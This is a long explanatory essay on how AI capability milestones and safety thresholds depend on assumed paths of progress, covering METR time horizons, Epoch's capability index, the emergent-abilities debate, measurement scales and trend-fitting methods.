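# Linear and non-linear milestones for AI capability thresholds and safety targets

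## What a milestone assumes about the path of progress

AI developers, regulators and forecasters use milestones to decide when to act as AI systems improve. A milestone is a stated level of capability or safety that someone intends to forecast, check or act on, such as a model being able to do a month-long programming task or coach a novice through building a chemical weapon. A milestone is also a threshold if crossing it triggers a duty or an action. A safety target is a level of safety that a system or its developer should reach or keep. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated policies in 2025 on managing the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

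A plan built on a milestone sets a level to reach and also assumes something about the path, which is how the measure changes between two dates.

### Three paths to the same number

Suppose a test score must rise from 10 to 90 out of 100 in four years. Here are three ways it could get there.

| Year | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Flat, then a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
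| 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | 10 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An evaluator who checks at year two measures 50 on both the straight line and the S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. That measurement doesn't distinguish the two paths, although they are about to separate. The curve is at its steepest, gaining about 27 points a year against the line's 20, and will soon slow as it nears 100. On the flat path, the evaluator measures 10 and reports two years without progress. Anyone who extends that record forecasts 10 for year four, which is 80 points too low.

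The tie at 50 depends on the choice of curve. If the measure had a ceiling of 180, an S-shaped curve through the same two endpoints would be at about 35 at year two. A manager who had assumed a straight line would expect 50 and see a 15-point shortfall, even though the programme is on course to reach its target on time.

A straight-line path shows equal gains in equal times on a stated scale, and any path that bends, levels off, falls or jumps on that scale is non-linear. The right-hand column of the table has a plateau (a stretch without gain) followed by a jump, which is a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. A dip is a temporary fall. The table has none, but *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) points out that AI has had plateaus and even regressions before. A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend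 changes slope, though the actual change may be more gradual. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single breakpoint to mark the start of an acceleration, but acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous.

### Dates, checkpoints and triggers

How much the path matters depends on how someone has written the milestone.

The simplest milestone sets a level and a date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has forecast that around 2030 AI systems will manage software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. It stands by this forecast in a note on the limits of its own measurements (METR, 2026). A milestone like this allows any path of progress before the date, so nobody can be certain it has failed until the date arrives. But whoever set the date usually assumed a path, even if the milestone doesn't include one. METR, for example, arrived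 at 2030 by extending a trend.

A path with interim checkpoints makes the assumption explicit. In the example above, the planners would choose one column of the table and compare each year's reading with it. They would catch a real failure early, but they would also raise a false alarm whenever progress followed a different column. If they had chosen the straight line and progress followed the flat path, the reading at year two would be 40 points below the line, and they might well conclude that the capability wasn't coming.

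The remaining design is a threshold with no date, which triggers whenever a system crosses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the company judged its model Astra to have met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. The definition applies regardless of when a model reaches that level or what came before. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a political advantage, because people who expect a dangerous capability any day now can agree on the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive.

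The path matters again once someone has to apply such a threshold. Safeguards take time to build and tests happen at intervals, so developers need to start preparing at a warning level below the threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin. Suppose the threshold in the example is 90, the warning level is 70, and the safeguards take a year to prepare. On the straight line, the score passes 70 at year three, which leaves exactly a year. The S-shaped curve leaves nearly fifteen months. On the path with the jump, there may be no warning, because an evaluator who tests every six months could measure 10 in one test and 90 in the next. Developers who choose a 20-point margin and a test every six months are therefore in effect forecasting the path, even if they don't intend to.

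Published work on thresholds allows for this to some degree. Carnegie Endowment recommends a "buffer", meaning that safeguards are due when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. It also suggests that companies draw up a roadmap showing how many years they expect to have. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes tests that assess when a system is approaching a threshold. As a fallback, Google's framework, as Carnegie Endowment quotes it, provides for putting deployment or development on hold if a model reaches the evaluation threshold before the safeguards are ready.

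All of these are level thresholds, which a system crosses when a measure reaches a given value. A rate threshold depends on the path, because a system crosses it when the measure rises by a given amount within a given period. If the threshold is 22 points in a year, the straight line never crosses it, even though it ends at 90. The S-shaped curve crosses it in the second year, with a gain of 25 points, and the jump crosses it in the fourth, with a gain of 80. Rate thresholds are rarer than level thresholds, though Anthropic has written one for the pace of AI progress.

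### What the milestones measure

The month-long task in METR's forecast is a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this measure to put AI performance in human terms, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt well over a hundred tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. For some tasks it has only expert estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The predicted chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. The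 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work; METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The estimates are imprecise as well. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

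The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is broader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can work out which benchmarks are harder and place all the models on a common scale, even when an old model and a new one never sat the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

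expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula describes an S-shaped curve, so if the ECI rises in a straight line, the score on any one benchmark rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A steeper slope makes the rise more abrupt. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same steady progress would therefore look gradual on WeirdML and rather sudden on ARC-AGI.

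Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It measures a developer's input and does not directly measure what the model can do. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls compute thresholds an unreliable proxy for risk, but acknowledges that compute is easy to measure, relevant to many risks and known long before any harm could occur. Having this information early is useful if capabilities might jump suddenly, because a regulator can act on a compute figure without waiting for a capability test.

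A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying capability thresholds to safeguards. Its core is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they aren't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the capability threshold as the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that companies could set that level by starting from a limit on the estimated risk itself and working back to the capability at which a model would exceed it.

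### Two meanings of "linear"

METR describes its 2030 forecast as a "linear extrapolation", but its tracker page reports that an exponential trend fits the time-horizon data much better than a linear one. The two statements are consistent because "linear" refers to a logarithmic chart in the first and an ordinary chart in the second. Each equal step up a logarithmic chart multiplies the value by the same amount, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary chart. Exponential growth, such as a time horizon that doubles every six or seven months, therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

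The choice of scale can greatly change an intermediate milestone. If a time horizon of one hour must reach 167 hours in five years, a straight line on an ordinary scale requires about 34 hours at the end of the first year, while a straight line on a logarithmic scale requires about 2.8 hours. A model that reached three hours would be far behind on the first plan and slightly ahead on the second, so "linear progress" is ambiguous unless the scale is specified.

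### Simple milestones and flexible ones

One argument for a straight line is that it takes little to specify. Two values, two dates and a scale determine every checkpoint in between, so an outsider can calculate the checkpoints and a developer who falls behind cannot quietly redraw the curve. More complex curves also need parameters that may be hard to estimate from the data. METR rejects an S-shaped fit for time horizons partly because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Curves that bend upward have a similar problem. According to METR, one poorly known parameter for how growth speeds up in the AI Futures timelines model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

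Even if the path is simple, the measure used to plot it may not be. *How to game the METR plot* objects that frontier progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks, so a model that happened to do well on a few of them could shift the whole trend. *General capability* questions whether equal steps on a scale are equal steps in ability; it compares the ECI to IQ, where the move from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment as the move from 85 to 100. Outsiders may also be unable to check the number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but that the values OpenAI published come from its internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

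The case for flexible milestones is that progress has been uneven and may continue to be. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Leicht argues that a plateau is the most treacherous of these for policy, because politicians relax and the people who warned of rapid progress lose credibility. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, so progress can be explosive when a new method or new money arrives. If developers had discovered today's language models when computing was a hundred times more cost-efficient, he suggests, there would have been far less time to assess the risks. Under a straight-line plan, the quiet years before that discovery would have looked like a shortfall, with no sign that the potential for rapid progress was growing.

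Leicht proposes giving regulators the staff, access and tools to follow the field, rather than relying on any fixed framework. OpenAI's proposal would also let limits move as confidence in safety techniques grows. But once a flexible plan permits plateaus, a developer can call any missed safety checkpoint a plateau, and nobody outside the company has grounds to disagree unless the plan stated beforehand how long a plateau may last.

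## Choosing the scale on which progress is measured

People have to agree on the units of measurement before they can decide whether a missed checkpoint was a plateau. Scores on a test marked out of 100 must level off as systems approach full marks, however fast the systems are improving. In other units, the same results may form a straight line or even curve upward.

### Scores that run out of room

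Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. Guessing earns 25%. GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Gains were smaller over the next two years, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% and then GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating.

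In percentage points, the yearly gain fell from 2.3 to 1.5. But when little room remains, a small gain in points can be a large share of it. The usual correction is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 90% about 2.2, and a score of 99% about 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is therefore slightly larger on the logit scale than the step from 50% to 90%. The logit scale has no upper limit, so a system's logit can keep rising in a straight line while its percentage score levels off near 100%.

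The ordinary logit assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%. On MMLU, the lower limit is probably nearer 25% because of guessing, and the upper limit nearer 93% because of faulty questions, which means replacing the odds with (score − 25) / (93 − score).

| Scale for MMLU scores | Gain 2023 to 2024 | Gain 2024 to 2025 | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.3 | 1.5 | −35% |
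| Logit, limits 0 and 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 | −25% |
| Logit, limits 25% and 93% | 0.47 | 0.45 | −3% |

The slowdown nearly vanishes in the last row, but this is weak evidence of steady progress because moving the ceiling by one point changes the result. The pace falls by 10% with a ceiling of 94% and rises by 11% with a ceiling of 92%. Lee also warns that differences between 88% and 93% could be random noise. A milestone near the top of a bounded test therefore depends mostly on where the ceiling is assumed to be.

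Time horizons have no maximum, and a logarithmic scale suits them better. But METR's task suite does have a ceiling, because its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours. When a system starts to solve those, METR can no longer tell how much further the system's abilities extend, so the confidence interval widens. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Raising the ceiling is expensive. Even if METR could find someone willing to do a 160-hour task, timing that person would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour.

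### The dispute over emergent abilities

The opposite problem arises near the bottom of a scale, where real improvement may not show up. This problem was central to a dispute that began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

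"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but appeared in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. It then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and 10²³ for LaMDA. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, but greater scale was enough for Google's PaLM to beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the change of architecture they had proposed.

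A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. Many of the tests gave credit only for a wholly correct answer. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

chance of a wholly correct answer ≈ p^L

For a 50-token answer the arithmetic runs as follows.

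| Accuracy per token | Wholly correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5, while the share of perfect answers goes from almost none to a few to a majority. Some of the jump in the last row occurs because the error rate falls fivefold there, after only halving in the step before. If the error rate halved every time, starting from 10%, the share of perfect answers would go 0.5%, 7.7%, 28%, 53%, 73%. That growth speeds up early on but has no sudden jump.

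An apparent cliff also requires few measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues point to small test sets and to gaps between model sizes. A model with a 0.5% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. The GPT-3 family available to them had only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. The formula also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but treat it as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape.

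They tested the idea by rescoring the same outputs. On two arithmetic tasks, the GPT-3 family's sudden gains became gradual when scored by the number of edits needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced the effect deliberately in image classifiers, whose smooth improvement looked sudden when success required classifying a whole set of images correctly.

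Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that language models might still have emergent abilities. The US House Science Committee was less cautious, writing that rigorous statistics had "debunked" Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding gains look like emergence. They doubted that this fully explained emergence, partly because sudden gains also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

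### When the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters

Even when a smooth score accurately measures a model's progress, it may be the wrong score for a threshold. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. CSET likewise observes that a model that can almost do a task isn't much more useful than one that can't do it at all. The same applies to harmful tasks. An attacker whose intrusion needs 50 correct steps gains little from a system that usually gets 47 right, if nobody is there to fix the other three.

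This suggests setting the threshold on the whole task, because that is where the harm lies, and watching the individual steps for early signs. In the 50-token example, a 50% chance of completing the task requires 98.6% accuracy per token. An accuracy of 95% per token would look close to that level, even though the model would complete the whole task only 7.7% of the time.

But someone has to find the right smooth score beforehand. CSET points out that the partial-credit measures came after researchers had seen the jumps. For planning a biological attack, it isn't obvious what a measure of partial progress would count. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match results in larger models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities remain unpredictable without a way to say which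 measures will jump and when.

Some bends also persist under smoother scoring. Wei shows one for transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where even the model's loss (how badly it predicts the correct text) breaks from its earlier trend. A survey that shares CSET's title, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below its cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

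The most detailed evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

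To check whether scoring had caused this, Du and colleagues rescored the two examination datasets by the probability a model gave to the correct option. The threshold remained under this score and under the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, but the Brier score had already been improving before the threshold. They reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better mastery of the task, and a simple case supports this. A model that gives one of four options, chosen at random, a 100% chance averages 1.5 on this score. A model that gives each option a 25% chance averages 0.75, which is better, though it is no better at identifying the correct option. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more generally that a metric's relation to mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form.

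Du and colleagues, however, found that performance "gradually climbs" once loss falls below a breakpoint of 2.2. That makes their result less alarming than the word "emergent" suggests, but no easier to forecast. Someone who only had models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen four flat lines and no hint of where they would end. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharper breaks, which occurred together in several continuous measures during the training of small models. Large models may or may not do the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably suggests that claims of such breaks are stronger if the effect survives a change of metric, data subset and prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

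### Putting systems and tasks on one scale

None of this helps an evaluator compare a score on an easy test with a score on a hard one. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does so by estimating the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question together. A common version is

logit(p) = a(θ − b)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones. With a = 1, a system answers correctly 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and 88% of the time if it is two units above. If all questions have the same discrimination, this is a Rasch model, and one extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log odds of a correct answer on every question.

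The ECI formula in the previous section has this form, with a whole benchmark in place of a question. Epoch AI chose the S-shaped curve as an approximation, supposing that scores rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is too hard or too easy to register the change. It concedes that no single number can cleanly capture what a model can do, but says it used one for simplicity. A further assumption is that, once ability is known, success on one question should not help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) considers this assumption more problematic for some AI benchmarks.

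The units also need a convention. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a related model to adjust AI prices for quality, notes that its capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, and that neither affects its price index. These two choices are harmless because changing them keeps equal gaps equal, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

A larger freedom is harder to dismiss. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) recalls a point made by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1975, that any transformation of the ability scores that preserves their order gives an equally valid model. Take the formula above with a = 1, and let A = e^θ and B = e^b. Then

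p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) = A / (A + B)

Three systems with θ at 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced. On the A scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Both scales predict the same chance of success on every question, so test results cannot be used to choose between them. Some researchers defend the θ intervals because a statement about log odds has a definite meaning. That is true, but such a statement describes the odds of answering certain questions correctly, which may not be the right measure of ability.

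The time-horizon chart contains exactly this choice. With one slope β for all systems, METR's logistic curve becomes

logit(p) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where h is the system's 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. Ability is log₂ h and difficulty is log₂ t. Plotting ability corresponds to METR's logarithmic chart and plotting h to an ordinary one, and the fit to the data is the same in both.

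### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

That formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In place of the straight relation they put a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces, and required only that it never fall:

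logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each of the 26 systems has its own ability α, but they all share the slope β and the curve f, which converts human time into difficulty for an AI. A fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for similarity between repeated runs. The second addition mattered because systems passed every run or failed every run on 83% of the tasks they attempted, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

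The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. As an illustration, if the first step added 0.2 units of difficulty and the second added 1, developers whose systems gain 1 unit of ability a year would need about ten weeks for the first step and a year for the second. A chart of horizons would show fast progress followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose steadily.

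METR's own chart hardly shows this. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability α, once rescaled, almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and did so more closely than their corrected horizons. METR assumed a linear relation, and so seems to have measured something very close to Rasch ability and labelled it in minutes and hours. If so, equal steps on its logarithmic chart are roughly equal steps in this ability, but the times beside them are unreliable in the middle of the range, where some corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

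The evidence for the new curve is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models on some groups of tasks and predicted results on the rest, and both versions of the curve did better than the straight-line relation on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to separate from noise. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction barely changes estimates at the current frontier. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's estimates.

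Their warning about longer tasks matters more for milestones. METR's data stop at about 30 hours, so they don't show how difficulty changes with task length between there and the 167 hours of METR's month-long milestone. If difficulty hardly rises over that range, a modest improvement could carry a system through it, but if it rises steeply, the milestone will arrive later than the trend implies. Extending a straight line through today's horizons means assuming that the relation between difficulty and task length stays the same.

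### The case against any natural unit

The corrected curve still converts one measured quantity into another. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, doubts that any such conversion measures capability in general. Saying that AI is accelerating, or that a new model was a big leap, requires a vertical axis on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis thinks no existing measure provides that.

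His argument involves two inferences. The first is from test results to the trait that the test measures, such as a tendency to answer mathematics questions correctly. The second is from that trait to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Each inference may preserve order, so that the better scorer is probably better at what people care about, and still stretch some gaps and shrink others. Item response theory can at best establish the intervals for the first inference. For example, a doubling of a typist's speed is meaningful as a measurement, but it doesn't imply that she has become twice as good a secretary.

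Time horizons look like a stronger candidate, because hours have a true zero and meaningful multiples. Lewis considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. METR's estimate rose from just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, so this one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale the update is about 1.3 doublings, which is more believable. But a scale chosen because its results seem plausible can't then be used as independent evidence that progress is steady. Lewis also suspects that much of the exponential trend reflects human completion times, which seem to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for people.

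One could reply that early thermometers had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand somewhat differently, so scales based on them disagreed until physicists had a theory of temperature. Lewis accepts the comparison and thinks AI measurement may be at a similar stage, or may never get past it. The match between Rasch ability and METR's horizons gives some support to the logarithmic scale, but both come from the same tasks, so the match is closer to a consistency check than to independent confirmation. Another reply is to define capability by economic value, which is measured in money. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, but value also depends on how quickly firms adopt a system and what they use it for.

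His argument seems right about "capability" in general. It is a much weaker objection to a milestone that names a task, because a regulator doesn't need a unit of general intelligence to find out whether a system completes a given kind of attack half the time.

### What survives a change of scale

In the earlier example, a time horizon must grow from 1 hour to 167 hours in five years. If it grows exponentially, this is its path in hours and in doublings.

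| Question about the path | Measured in hours | Measured in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| When does the horizon reach 167 hours? | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Which is higher, year 3 or year 4? | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| When is it halfway there? | Year 4.3 | Year 2.5 |
| How much of the distance is behind it at year 4? | 36% | 80% |
| How does the last year's gain compare with the first year's? | 60 times as large | The same |

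The first two answers agree because converting hours to doublings preserves order. A system that passes 167 hours passes the equivalent mark in doublings on the same day. An order-preserving change of scale therefore doesn't affect when a system reaches a level threshold, provided the threshold is converted too. It also doesn't affect whether the measure rose, fell or stayed flat over a given period.

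The protection has limits, because a coarse score can hide differences in ability. A weaker and a stronger system may both score 0 out of 100 on an exact-match test, and a system that is improving may appear to have plateaued for the same reason. Replacing the test is riskier, so the choice of task needs justification even if the choice of axis doesn't. A new benchmark with more programming, for example, may reverse the ranking of two models and change the date on which one of them crosses the threshold.

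The remaining rows concern distances, which depend on the scale. In the example, changing the scale moves the halfway point by almost two years, and progress constantly accelerates when measured in hours but keeps a steady pace in doublings. A jump, meaning a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicts, can also shrink to an ordinary step on another scale, although a smooth rescaling will not remove a true break in an otherwise continuous path. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up is therefore a finding about ECI points, and a rule that triggers when the pace doubles has to specify its scale.

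## Fitting a trend and testing it against alternatives

Once the scale is fixed, a forecaster has to choose a curve, and two curves can give the same values for every model so far but differ by years on when the next level will be reached. Working in a fixed order limits the forecaster's room to choose a curve they already prefer. The forecaster decides which models to include, writes down the candidate curves, fits each one to the early data only, and then scores its predictions on the later data. A curve with many adjustable parameters can pass very close to the points used to fit it, but that close fit doesn't help it predict later points.

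### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good example of this procedure. Epoch AI tested for a recent speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI built the mathematics and WeirdML indices with item response models like those described earlier.

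The choice of models can affect the fitted trend. If companies release models more often, a chart with one point per release gives busy periods more weight, and progress can look faster than it was. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that beat all earlier ones, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two recorded the best available score on each day. One held it flat between record-setting models, and the other interpolated. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

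Epoch then fitted eight curves. Here y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each type of model | Pace and level can both change |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a breakpoint | Pace can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
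| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | Constant percentage growth above a |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

For time horizons, y is a logarithm, so the global line represents exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve represents faster-than-exponential growth.

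Epoch scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, until it ran out of data. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff:

RMSE = √(average of (actual − predicted)²)

Epoch chose the six-month forecasting distance in advance, as a compromise: long enough to be a real forecast, but short enough for the small amount of data. It also checked whether removing one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first. Curves that beat the leader in at least 5% of these checks counted as joint best.

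On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. They started from a higher level than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

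WeirdML V2 may be the exception for either of two reasons. Companies had not aimed their recent training at its restricted conditions, so progress there may have stayed steady. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and the speed-up may be smaller in other fields. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check answers automatically, and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) works well.

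The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. Nobody fitting curves to the ECI in June 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for a type of model that appeared three months later. Scoring on later data penalises a curve for fitting noise, but it can't correct for choosing the list of curves after seeing the whole chart. The five smooth curves on the list are set up to bend upward, and none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling. Epoch's test is therefore good evidence against a constant pace since 2023 but provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

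### METR's doubling times

METR fits the global line to the logarithm of the time horizon:

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t / d

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then in days, and d is the doubling time. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times for three periods, with 95% intervals for some of them (METR, 2026).

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Expanded suite |
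|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The fitted trend is faster when the period starts later. On the expanded suite, the pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the pace since 2019. This agrees with Epoch's finding but doesn't independently support it, because Epoch used the same horizons. Fitting only the models since 2024 in effect places a breakpoint at the start of that year and leaves fewer models to support the new slope.

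The fitted trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 196.5-day figure also combines old and new estimates, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

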